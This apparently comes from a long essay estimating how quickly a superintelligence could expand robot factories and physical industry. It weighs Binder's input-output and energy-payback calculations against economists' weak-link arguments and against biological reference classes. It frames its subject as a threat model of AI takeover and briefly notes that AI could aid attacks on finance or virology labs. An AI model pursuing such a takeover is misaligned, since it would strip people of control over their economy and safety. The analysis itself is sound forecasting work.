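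This error can go in either direction. When Binder used tables with only 45 industries, America's growth rate came out at 0.54 instead of 0.61, and he infers that coarse data make his estimates too low. That inference makes sense where a growing economy can favour products that need little capital, but not for a product the economy can't do without, such as the precision reducers in robot joints. Binder concedes that a semiconductor bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry, although he doubts there is one.

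The imaginary planner in Part 2 knows every industry's requirements and never orders the wrong thing. Human investors would do worse. A superintelligence might do almost as well as the planner if it controlled the whole economy, but it would control very little at first and would have to bid against other buyers for the same machine tools.

Input-output tables also omit know-how. They list the presses and power that a bearing factory uses, but not the months its staff spent learning to stop ruining bearings. Binder partly allows for this in Part 3 by adding a start-up delay in 19 industries, including smelting and chipmaking, which he then cuts to about a third for AI. But the best start-up times so far come from experienced teams, and his fastest-growing economy devotes sixteen times as large a share of its output to machinery. Those teams would be spread very thin unless the AI first learned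 their skills and copied them everywhere.

An economy could grow quickly without reinvesting all its output. Binder calculates that one reinvesting half would still double every 20 months. During the transition, saving more than about 70% of output does not speed up growth, because the factories that make capital goods are already running at full capacity. Binder also expects competition to push saving up. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the production of the second after two years.

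### Tasks that stay unautomated

Many economists expect far slower growth, mainly because they think automation will be incomplete. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the remaining tasks "weak links" because they limit total output. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, for example, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth would speed up a lot only after AI had taken over the vast majority of such tasks. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) bases that forecast on Jones's work, but notes that Jones expects AI itself to keep improving rapidly.

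*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) bases this view on American history since the mid-twentieth century. Machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Automation therefore raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports that it accounts for about half of past growth. But as automated tasks become cheaper, a larger share of spending goes to the tasks people still do, which slows growth.

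The resulting forecasts are very different from Binder's. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's projection that output will be 4% higher by 2040, with explosive growth perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

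How much the remaining tasks limit output depends on how many there are and how well other work can make up for them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a formula. If a fraction f of tasks still needs people, and AI does unlimited amounts of everything else, output rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ).

The number ρ is negative, and the more negative it is, the less one task can make up for another. If ρ = −1 and a tenth of tasks still need workers, output rises a hundredfold. Unlimited amounts of the automated tasks raise output tenfold, and moving all the workers into the remaining tasks multiplies it by ten again.

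Binder's reply to the weak-link argument is a special case of this formula. He says that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated the rest. The formula gives that result when tasks can't substitute for one another at all, which is the most pessimistic assumption about substitution. But he also makes the optimistic assumption that people who lose their old jobs can do the remaining ones. Here is the greatest possible rise in output with 5% of tasks left to people.

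| Can other tasks make up for the missing ones? | Freed workers can do the remaining tasks | Freed workers can't do them |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20-fold | none |
| To some extent (ρ = −1) | 400-fold | 20-fold |

If the last 5% is moving boxes, almost anyone can help, and a 20-fold ceiling would not limit growth until long after the fast-takeover window had closed. If it is adjusting machine tools to a hundredth of a millimetre, which takes years to learn, growth could stall at the beginning. Erdil and Besiroglu take their range for ρ from studies of how easily whole economies substitute capital for labour, which don't show whether a steelworks can keep running without its best furnace operator.

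It also matters which part of the economy the remaining human tasks are in. Jones and Tonetti try to explain total economic output, which includes childcare and concerts. Binder counts only physical production, and points out that people may always prefer human singers without this slowing steel production. In the invented economy, a task that only humans could do would limit growth if it were in the machine works, but not if it were in the shoe factories. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical tasks that the economy can't do without. If there were one that AI could never do at any cost, human labour would remain a bottleneck even with unlimited computing power.

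Other models suggest that such bottlenecks might not last. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), AI uses data from tasks it already does to help it learn related ones. If every task is connected to others in this way, AI eventually automates all of them, and growth can become explosive even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another. In the short run, though, AI can take over a few well-connected industries while people still do most of the work elsewhere. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth is explosive despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough. Neither result includes an estimate of when the last important factory task would be automated.

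Binder and the economists therefore disagree less than it seems from their numbers. He calculates what happens after full automation, while they forecast how long a partly automated economy will last. Binder himself says that a prediction of slow growth is implicitly a prediction that full automation won't happen, and he allows that it may be right. His calculation does rule out one argument for slow growth, that machines take too long to make other machines for an economy to double in a year or two. Existing equipment, run by existing methods, could double the economy that fast if labour were plentiful and the mix of industries were right.

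But the tables don't show how likely any of that is. Estimating the probability requires separate judgements about whether robots will become good enough, whether governments will allow the buildout and whether anybody will pay for it. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at about even. They define explosive growth as more than 30% a year, a rate at which the economy doubles in about two and a half years. They warn against placing much confidence in those odds, because the estimate applies economic models well beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

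In a takeover, the people doing the unautomated tasks could stop work, and human suppliers could stop deliveries. But Jones notes that weak links may bring some dangers sooner even as they delay the benefits, because breaking one link can disable the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

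## Human industry or living things as the comparison

Binder calculated a growth rate from what industries buy and own. A forecaster can also estimate one from how fast similar past cases grew. People who doubt a fast takeover usually compare a superintelligence's robot factories with human industry, where stocks take years to double, while people who expect one often compare them with living things, some of which double in days or hours. Both sides use real measurements, but the fastest growth they cite is about 35,000 times as fast as the slowest.

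### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to predict a new one. Every new case belongs to many reference classes, and they can lead to different predictions. The logician John Venn invented an example in *The Logic of Chance*, his nineteenth-century book on probability. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but neither is enough for an Englishman with tuberculosis to decide whether to go, because he needs to know how English people with tuberculosis fare there.

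A superintelligence's factory network poses the same difficulty because it would be both an industrial system, like a carmaker and its suppliers, and a system that copies itself, like a colony of flies. Nobody has records of a system that is both.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works when each class is part of a broader one, as 50-year-old smokers are part of the class of all smokers. It doesn't help with Venn's Englishman, because neither of his classes contains the other. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects more than just people who define probability as a frequency. Those who treat a probability as a degree of belief can avoid it only by saying too little about which evidence should guide the belief.

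Forecasters often get good results from past cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum, and its members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked a member who had known many such teams how they had fared. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight. In a 1993 paper, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called forecasting from similar past cases the outside view, and forecasting from the details of one's own plan the inside view.

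Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure in which planners choose a class of finished projects, find the spread of their results, and place the new project within that spread. His figures for British transport planners implied that a railway needs 57% added to its estimated cost to have an 80% chance of staying within budget. Railway planners have many finished railways to learn from and seldom argue about whether to use a different comparison, but a superintelligence's first factories would have no such predecessors.

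### Ten doublings at five speeds

Suppose that a superintelligence starts with a thousand capable robots and wants a million, which takes about ten doublings.

| Comparison | Doubling time | From a thousand robots to a million |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of industrial robots | 8 years | 80 years |
| Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars in their boom years | 2 years | 20 years |
| Rats | 6 weeks | 14 months |
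| Fruit flies | 4 days | 40 days |
| The fastest microalgae | 2 hours | 20 hours |

If a takeover needs this many robots, the industrial rates are far too slow for it to happen within a few years. All the biological rates are fast enough, so it hardly matters whether a rat or a fly is the better comparison.

In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar say only that fruit fly populations can double in days. Four days is a reasonable figure, judging by data on house flies. *Resistance to insect growth regulators and age-stage, two-sex life table* gives doubling times of 3.7 to 5.9 days for house flies from five dairies in Riyadh. In the fastest population, each fly left about 89 offspring per 24-day generation, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every 3.7 days.

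The six weeks for rats is harder to check, because the breeding of wild rats varies a lot with season and habitat, according to *A Two-Year Ecological Study of Norway Rats (Rattus norvegicus)*. A rough calculation supports it. Suppose that a female has her first litter at 15 weeks and another every 6 weeks, and that two daughters from each litter survive to breed. The growth rate r per week then satisfies

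2e^(−15r) / (1 − e^(−6r)) = 1,

which gives r ≈ 0.10 and a doubling time of about seven weeks.

The two-hour doubling time for microalgae comes from exceptionally fast strains. *Genomic analysis and biochemical profiling of an unaxenic strain of Synechococcus sp* lists doubling times from 1.5 to almost 12 hours for cyanobacteria, which are bacteria that live on sunlight, and notes that differences in laboratory conditions make the figures hard to compare. *Screening microalgae isolated from urban storm- and wastewater systems as feedstock* describes 43 more ordinary strains, nearly all of them green algae, that took between 13 and 42 hours to double. Doubling times therefore vary by a factor of nearly thirty even among microalgae.

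### Why biology might be the right guide

Organisms show that matter can copy itself quickly from common materials. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman concludes from this only that systems can reproduce "at least this fast". Some bacteria with plenty of food divide every 20 to 60 minutes. Shulman estimates that fast cyanobacteria can double in a day on sunlight alone. Fruit flies can have hundreds of offspring in a few weeks, and each offspring has a brain, so the flies are copying a kind of computer as well as a body.

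Davidson and Hadshar chose flies and rats because the self-copying machines would have to build other machines, and those would have to build everything in a modern economy. They thought bacteria might be too simple to begin such a chain, so they looked for the fastest-breeding animals with brains. They worried that fruit flies might also be too weak and simple, so they added rats as a more conservative example.

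Some estimates of the highest speed an industrial explosion could reach are based on how fast animals such as rats reproduce. These animals are better evidence that a speed is possible than that nothing could exceed it, because evolution didn't select only for fast reproduction. A rat also has to escape cats and survive winters, and the energy it spends on that doesn't go into making more rats. Engineers might do better, as they did when they built aircraft faster than any bird.

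Davidson and Hadshar also try to derive biological speeds by starting from industry. They assume robots that double in a year and multiply until they use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That much sunlight could power a hundred trillion robots, a billion times the number of humanoids companies had made at the time of writing. In their middle case, each thousandfold rise in production cuts the doubling time tenfold, so it ends at about nine hours. It ends at just under a week with the slowest learning they consider, and at less than a second with the fastest, which is absurd for anything with moving parts. The calculation adds little support, because almost any biological figure would fall within so wide a range.

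### Do bigger and more complicated things double more slowly?

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin raised the good objection to Shulman that doubling times seem to lengthen as organisms get larger and more complicated. Cyanobacteria can double in less than a day, small plants in a couple of days, insects in perhaps a week and mice in perhaps a couple of months. Human populations grow by about 4% a year at best, doubling in 17 years. A whole economy, with its computer chips and hundreds of materials, is more complicated than a mouse, so perhaps it would take years to double.

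Shulman agreed that the trend is real but thought it had causes that wouldn't apply to machines. One is the need to find food. Wild birds spend much of their energy looking for it, whereas farm chickens with unlimited feed grow enormous in six weeks. The other is the years every child spends learning, which a copied AI can skip.

His point about learning is strong. The chicken is a weaker example because it shows how fast a body can grow, not how fast a population can. A chick that grows from 40 grams to 2.5 kilograms in six weeks doubles its weight every week, but a flock can't double that fast because hens take months to start laying and farmers have to grow the feed. Similarly, a factory might produce robots very quickly while the supply of factories, steel and electricity grows much more slowly.

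Anyone who takes the rat as a model for a robot economy has to explain why size shouldn't matter. The biologist Tom Fenchel found in 1974 that maximum population growth slows with roughly the fourth root of body mass. A factory of 10,000 tonnes weighs about 33 million times as much as a rat, and the fourth root of 33 million is 76. Multiplying the rat's six-week doubling time by 76 gives almost nine years, close to the doubling time of today's industrial robots. There's no reason to believe this figure, since factories aren't animals and the same rule would have humans doubling every five months, far faster than they can.

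### Where organisms and factories differ

A fly only has to make more flies, while a robot economy would have to make gearboxes, transformers, chips and the furnaces for all of them, using materials and temperatures that would kill any cell. Shulman points out that brains also grow by cell division and form partly random connections, so nobody could load a trained AI into one the way they can copy it to a new processor. Even if somebody could grow brains in weeks, they would be less useful to an AI than chips.

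Some people suggest that a superintelligence might breed a great mass of insect-like tissue that reorganises into large working animals, much as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. These "biorobots" could then build ordinary mines and factories. This would answer the objection that living things make only themselves, and it could relieve a labour shortage very quickly. But the factories would still multiply only as fast as steel and machine tools allow, and nobody knows how to make such animals.

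The fastest-growing organisms also depend on an environment that somebody else prepared. *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* reports that a strain doubled every 1.9 hours in nutrient solution at 41°C, under constant bright light and with 3% carbon dioxide, around 70 times the level in ordinary air. If the tanks, lamps and heaters took a year to double, then once the existing tanks were full, the cell population could also double only once a year, however fast the cells could divide. Shulman accepts that making the equipment for ideal conditions could be slower than the growth itself.

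This difference partly favours industry, though. Little grows in most of the ocean because nutrients sink, and Shulman notes that plants can't cooperate to build a pump that would bring them back up. Builders can move water, ore and power to where they need them. Some organisms also grow quickly without much help, such as duckweed, which spreads across an untended pond in days. Outside the laboratory, the doubling time is days rather than hours, which is still far shorter than any industrial figure.

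The doubling times of these organisms don't include the billions of years evolution took to produce them. A superintelligence would have to design its copier before the copying could begin. If the design took two years and the copier then doubled every week, a thousandfold increase would take two years and ten weeks. A copier that doubled every day would get there only two months sooner. The design shouldn't take billions of years, because engineers can plan, unlike evolution, but the design time could easily matter more to the fast-takeover claim than the doubling time.

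Rapid growth also ends when food runs out. A cell weighing a trillionth of a gram that kept doubling every two hours would outweigh the Earth in eleven days. The urban strains mostly grew exponentially for up to three days, long enough for the fastest of them to multiply about 46-fold. *Picochlorum celeri*, a marine alga that can double in two hours under strong light, is among the most productive strains outdoors. It averaged about 31 grams per square metre a day there over four months, according to *Cas9 deletion of lutein biosynthesis in the marine alga Picochlorum celeri*. At that rate, a pond holding 100 grams per square metre would take more than three days to add another 100, and further growth would require a larger pond.

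*Toward Sustainability*, a review of chemical production with living cells, names slow growth and modest accumulation of biomass as a main obstacle to using such microbes in industry. Ecologists also find a gap between potential and actual growth when a species arrives in a new place. *Population growth lags in introduced species* uses each population's breeding rate and age at maturity to calculate how fast it could have grown, then checks whether the recorded numbers lagged behind.

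The food limit does not rule out the fast view, because going from a thousand robots to a million takes ten doublings, and the Earth has enough metal and sunlight for many more. But a machine economy would have to double its deliveries of ore and electricity each time, so to double in a week, it would need mines and power plants that also double in a week.

### Why human industry might be the right guide

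The dispute is about how fast factories, mines and power plants could multiply, and people have been building these for centuries. The records of that work include supply chains, accidents and late parts. Someone who estimates a robot factory's growth from a fly's has to guess how long a bearing plant would take to build, while someone who uses industrial records can look it up. No industry making complex goods has ever sustained a doubling time of days.

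But every industry on record relied on workers that it couldn't make, a limit that Binder emphasises. At Wiblin's figure of 4% a year, a workforce that grows only through births takes at least 17 years to double. The pace of past industrial growth therefore partly reflects how fast humans reproduce, and humans are among the slowest-breeding animals. If robots could do all the work, that rate would no longer limit industry.

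Binder proposes a different comparison for the early stage, when businesses are adopting AI. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. A new employee can start work at an existing desk, whereas a railway needs track before it can run. The comparison fits AI that works through a computer better than it fits robots, which have to be built first.

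Solar panels and smartphones doubled every two years, but a self-sufficient robot economy could double faster or slower than that. Manufacturers had no reason to outpace consumer demand, and a builder who wanted as many as possible might have grown faster. On the other hand, phone makers could get machinery, electricity and staff from a much larger economy that was barely growing, while an economy that doubled as a whole would have to produce its own inputs. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

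### Hanson's growth eras

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the economist Robin Hanson uses the history of the world economy as his comparison, dividing it into eras of steady growth separated by sudden jumps.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
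| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

He writes that if another jump of similar size came, the economy would soon double every week to a month. His own numbers give a longer doubling time, between about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) and three months (15 years divided by 60). If the jump were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would take about three years from the first clear departure from its usual growth pattern to reach annual doubling, and it might grow a millionfold within two more years.

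Hanson thinks that only machines able to replace human labour could cause such a jump, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. An improvement confined to one sector would do far less. He expected even nanotechnology to do little more than cut the cost of equipment for manufacturing, then under 10% of American output. His forecast requires only machines that can do most mental work about as well as people and that companies can produce faster than parents can raise children, not a superintelligence.

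Unlike the other two classes, this one includes times when an old growth rate stopped holding. Someone in 1700 who knew that output had doubled every 900 years for millennia, and extrapolated from that, would have badly underestimated growth over the next three centuries. This is a reason to doubt that today's rates will last through a change as large as the arrival of AI workers.

But it contains only two jumps. If the next jump is like the first two and we know nothing else about it, it is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three. The chance that it falls between 60 and 250 times is therefore only one in three. Hanson suggests there may have been two earlier jumps, with the emergence of animals and then of early humans. Counting those would raise the chance to three in five, but it would also mean treating the expansion of the universe and the growth of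 animal brains as earlier stages of the economy. He calls the evidence more speculative the further back it goes, and says it would be foolish either to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the patterns.

Hanson also measures the first era by population and the later ones by output or farming population. This probably doesn't change the broad picture, since hunters and gatherers owned little, but it makes the exact size of the jumps less meaningful. The series also doesn't show that another jump must come soon. Hanson notes that the economy doubled about nine times in the first era and seven in the second, and had doubled ten times in the third when he wrote, but two completed eras are very little evidence that jumps come after a set number of doublings.

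### Can a rule choose the class?

Human industry and living things each share only some of the causes that would determine a robot economy's growth, so choosing the cases with the most similar causes doesn't settle which to use. A robot economy could make all its own parts, including its workers, as a colony of flies does, but it would have to smelt metal, machine parts and move freight, as human industry does. Each class is a good guide only to the aspect it shares, so it is sensible to take the self-copying from biology and the time and equipment for each step from industry. Using Binder's production data roughly does this, and gives a doubling time of about a year.

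This is the best of the available rules, but following it means building a model instead of choosing a reference class. It also doesn't settle the dispute by itself, because to say which causes matter, a forecaster has to decide how much of the time each industrial step now takes would remain under a superintelligence, and the two sides disagree about that. It does let them argue about a particular step, such as how long a new furnace takes to build, instead of about the comparison with rats.

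A second possible rule is to prefer broad classes, because they contain more cases and leave less room to pick the convenient ones. The broadest class here is everything that grows, but its doubling times range from hours to 250,000 years, which is almost no help. Averaging across such different cases can also mislead badly. Suppose a forecaster thinks the doubling time is equally likely to be eight years, as for industrial robots, or six weeks, as for rats.

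- The average of the two doubling times is about four years, so robots would increase by about 70% in three years.
- Over the same three years, robots would increase 1.3-fold at the industrial rate and 67-million-fold at the rats' rate. The average of those increases is more than 30-million-fold.

Neither average describes the forecaster's belief that growth is equally likely to be slow or explosive. A forecast based on several classes should therefore keep them separate and give each a probability.

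The third rule is to choose the class that has predicted best in the past, which strongly favours industry. American car output rose from about 4,000 in 1900 to about 180,000 in 1910, doubling every 1.8 years, which is close to the figure for smartphones. A prediction of that doubling time from flies would have been wrong by a factor of more than 150. But people built and staffed those factories, so this record tests the industrial class only when humans direct and do the work. Over a longer period, the prediction that growth will continue at its present rate has been right in nearly every century but badly wrong twice.

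None of these rules is enough to settle on a single reference class. They give some reason to put most weight on industrial figures for the first few doublings, when a superintelligence would have to use existing machines and methods, and less weight as it replaces them. This weighting rests on a judgement about mechanisms, and someone who expects new technology within weeks would reasonably reject it.

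### Possibility and dates

Epoch AI reached a similar view of the biological comparison in July 2026. It called the fruit fly a nice existence proof that physical things can double very fast, but weak evidence on its own and prone to "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's example with a more favourable one. For instance, one side cites the slow spread of industrial robots, the other cites flies, and the first replies with elephants, but neither learns anything from this about how to build a robot factory.

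The criticism applies mainly to forecasts of dates. Flies disprove the broad claim that no complicated physical system could double in less than a year, even though they need food and can't make steel. But organisms provide no direct evidence against the narrower claim that an industry of steel, motors and chips can't double that fast, because none of them contains any of these things.

To predict a date, the forecaster also needs the probability that a superintelligence would find a way to copy machines at biological speeds, and how long that would take. Suppose he puts the chance of such machines within three years of its arrival at 5%. If biologists then discovered an alga that doubles in one hour instead of two, he would have no reason to raise his estimate to 10%, since two hours was already much faster than a takeover would need. To change his estimate, he would need evidence about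 which parts of a fast copier engineers can already specify and which parts nobody yet knows how to make. Shulman told Patel that he would bet on technology moving beyond biology in some important ways, but that he preferred not to rely on that bet because he could reach many of the same conclusions from more widely accepted premises.

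## Estimating the pace from engineering and physical limits

A forecaster who can't settle on a comparison class can instead specify a machine and calculate how fast it could copy itself. This is a kind of exploratory engineering, which Armstrong and Sandberg describe in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) as working out which techniques known physics allows and future scientists could plausibly reach. They warn that showing that physics allows a machine is much easier than estimating when, how or whether anybody could build it.

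The method suits this dispute because its inputs are mostly masses, energies and reaction times. For example, making aluminium takes the same minimum energy whether a person or a superintelligence runs the smelter.

### Epoch AI's three steps

In July 2026 Epoch AI called for more work of this kind, with explicit assumptions about AI. It proposed three steps.

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. One example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards at a large fraction of the speed of light.
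2. State the assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

One objection is that economists already do this when they model growth after AGI. Epoch AI answers that even a hundredfold rise in world output wouldn't tell anyone whether AIs could build nanotechnology. Another objection is that the future is too uncertain. Epoch AI points to Arthur C. Clarke, who described how three satellites could relay signals around most of the world about 19 years before it happened, though it admits to choosing examples that suit its case.

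Critics also doubt that anyone can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI suggests modelling something weaker, a billion AIs that are each at least as good as the top human experts. If those could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too. But if they would need thirty years, a superintelligence might still find a faster way. Epoch AI thinks a slow result would be useful too, because people could then argue about which extra ability would shorten the time.

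### How energy payback limits growth

The only public example Epoch AI could think of is Binder's work on energy. Unlike the earlier calculations in his series, it covers a system nobody has built, and it assumes plentiful robot labour and decades of engineering advances but no nanotechnology.

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce the energy required to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days. If all the output of such panels goes into making more of them, their number grows by a tenth each day. A payback time of T therefore caps the growth rate:

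g ≤ 1 / T, so doubling time ≥ 0.69 T.

With a ten-day energy payback, the number of panels can't double in less than about a week, even if labour, factories and raw materials cost nothing. An economy that runs on the panels can't keep growing faster than their number does unless it reduces the energy it uses per unit of output.

In Binder's data on American industry, solar power in a fully electrified economy has a payback time of about 1.6 years, which limits growth to one doubling every 1.1 years. By the same measure, machine tools would take only about a month to make their own replacements. Energy therefore seems more likely than machine tools to limit a solar-powered buildout.

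### A solar grid that lasts one year

Much of the material in today's panels helps them survive 25 years outdoors. A fast-growing economy can use flimsier equipment, so Binder designs everything to last one year. His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, slightly more than office paper. Machines unroll it on the ground and staple it down. Two layers of perovskite, a type of light-absorbing crystal, turn sunlight into electricity. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

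At a sunny site, a square metre of ground receives about 200 watts, averaged over day and night. The panel converts 25% of that and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. Making the panel takes 4.1 MJ, so it needs 4,100,000 / 40 ≈ 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day, to generate the energy used to make the panel alone.

Delivering the power where and when factories need it takes much more energy. The table covers a grid with overnight storage and 1,000 km of transmission.

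| Part of the grid | Energy to make it, per watt delivered | Contribution to payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels, including extra ones to cover losses | 154 kJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 572 kJ | 6.6 days |
| Iron-air batteries | 174 kJ | 2.0 days |
| Total | 900 kJ | 10.4 days |

The factories that make these parts also take energy to build. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 terajoules to build, and the metal it makes in a year takes 62 terajoules to produce. The cell therefore needs about 16 days to make metal that embodies as much energy as the cell itself.

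In an economy that grows slowly, such costs hardly matter, because each factory spreads them over decades. In one that grows quickly, most factories are new. At a growth rate of g per day their average age is 1/g days, so faster growth lengthens the payback time. Binder adds up 36 processes and gets, in days,

payback time = 10.4 + 154g.

The growth rate g can be at most one divided by the payback time, so its maximum satisfies 154g² + 10.4g = 1. That maximum is 0.054 per day, a doubling every 13 days.

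Allowing time to build the factories and process the materials raises this to 16 days. Binder considers four versions of the grid, with and without storage and long-distance transmission. Their doubling times stay between about ten days and a month, even with a 12-day delay at every link in the supply chain.

These figures use the AI model Claude's estimates that most factories take two to three weeks to build and the hottest take up to five. Those build times seem wildly optimistic, but the result depends on them less than one might expect. If every factory took six months, the same method would give a doubling time of about 33 days, because the factories embody so little energy compared with what they produce. But more than forty factories would then have to be under construction for each one in operation, and the energy calculation doesn't account for where the robots and cranes for all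 those sites would come from.

### Missing materials, chips and robots

Some parts of this design are not yet mass-produced. Perovskite cells of this kind have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory but are not yet sold on the scale required. Researchers have tested the battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, and the design needs it to last a year. Early failures would matter less than they would to an ordinary power company, because a grid that doubles every 16 days would be 32 times as large after 80 days, and its oldest equipment would be a small share of the total.

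Some elements would run short as the grid grew. Supplying 18 terawatts, the world's current power use, would take about a third of known caesium reserves. Supplying four times as much would use up known iodine reserves. Seawater contains far more iodine than those reserves, and other perovskites might not need caesium.

A larger gap is that Binder's estimate leaves out the rest of the economy. He calculates the fastest growth that energy would permit, and the actual rate could be much lower. In his own figures for robot labour with today's technology and fossil fuels, oil and gas extraction has the tightest cap of any industry, and that cap would permit a doubling every four weeks. But because all the industries have to expand together, the whole economy could double no faster than every seven months, or every five and a half months if energy were free.

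A grid that doubles in two weeks would allow an economy to double in two weeks only if somebody also redesigned most other industries. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from first principles.

Binder's work also leaves out the third step that Epoch AI proposes. It estimates how fast the grid could multiply, but not how long AIs of a stated ability would take to develop the grid.

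### Closure

The mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine could copy itself without logical contradiction. Sceptics had argued that such a machine would need a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on for ever. In von Neumann's informal version, a machine surrounded by spare parts follows instructions on a tape to assemble a duplicate, then copies the tape, so the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) points out that this machine is given its parts ready-made.

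A real factory has to make or buy its parts and materials, and the share it can make itself is called its closure. A NASA summer study in 1980 addressed this problem in its design for a lunar factory. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon, mine the soil and make another 100 tons of its own machinery each year. Freitas and Zachary (1981) say that the team chose the 100-ton mass and the one-year copying time as trial values, then checked that rough estimates of the machinery and power were consistent with them. The one-year copying time therefore doesn't independently support the annual doublings that Binder calculates from industrial data.

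A factory that can't make one of its own parts can add a machine to make it, but that machine has parts of its own. Suppose each part the factory must make adds m new parts to the list on average. A list of 1,000 parts grows to 1,000 / (1 − m), which is 2,000 if m is 0.5 and 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Zachary argue that human industry proves the list can end, since our machines already make all our machines, but they say nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

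The last few per cent of parts and raw materials are the hardest for a factory to supply for itself. Freitas and Zachary cite studies that put achievable closure for factories in space at 90 to 96%. The remainder, which some engineers call "vitamin parts", includes microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The lunar factory could get over 90% of the materials it needed by processing 2 to 14 tons of soil for each ton of product. Getting all of them would take 45 tons of soil with the study's simplified 18-element design, and almost 3,000 tons with the 84 elements that American industry used. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) therefore favours simple machines over sophisticated ones for a newer lunar design.

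Imports also have to grow with the factory. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) says the 1980 seed factory assumed only 80% closure, meaning it could make 80% of its own mass. At that level, turning one 100-ton factory into 1,024 would take about 20,000 tons of parts from Earth. At 96% it would take about 4,000 tons. A superintelligence on Earth could buy what it couldn't make, but its suppliers would have to double their deliveries each time it doubled its factories.

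Armstrong and Sandberg included self-copying machines in their calculation of whether a civilisation could colonise other galaxies. In one step, automated machinery starts with a square kilometre of solar panels, takes Mercury apart and turns it into solar collectors in 31 years. They assume that each batch of rock takes five years to become working collectors. Since 31 years is only about six such cycles, this assumption largely determines the result. Whether a cycle takes five years or fifty hardly matters for a project that spans galaxies, but someone forecasting a takeover within three years needs to know the cycle time.

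### The dispute over nanotechnology

Machines that build with individual molecules, if they can exist, might avoid many of these supply chains. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents an exchange between Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea, and Richard Smalley, a Nobel prizewinner in chemistry. Smalley argued that a robot arm can't control all the atoms in a reaction, because the "fingers" it would need are too fat and too sticky. Drexler replied that his machines need no such fingers, since they would hold whole reactive molecules in position and let them react by ordinary chemistry. He expected the machines to be enormously productive, because parts a million times smaller can move a million times as often. Smalley answered that pushing molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He said enzymes control reactions well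 enough, but the ones we know work in water, where they can't make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found the reliability of such manufacturing very hard to predict and called for experiments, according to *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, a summary by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler cofounded.

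### Limits that apply to every director

A proven physical limit, unlike a record of slow projects, would refute a stated speed for every director, including a superintelligence.

Available sunlight limits how long a solar-powered robot economy on Earth could keep doubling. If it started at one megawatt and doubled every two weeks, it would double 52 times in two years and need about 26,000 times as much sunlight as reaches the planet, which better management couldn't supply. Twenty doublings, which would take about nine months, would need only about one terawatt, a small fraction of the sunlight available. The limit therefore rules out growth at that speed for two years, but leaves open whether an economy could sustain it for nine months.

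A limit on speed itself is harder to prove because it must hold for every possible method. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for making each material from raw materials in the ground and air. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, so even a superintelligence could cut their energy use per tonne by at most about half, though it could also design things that use less metal.

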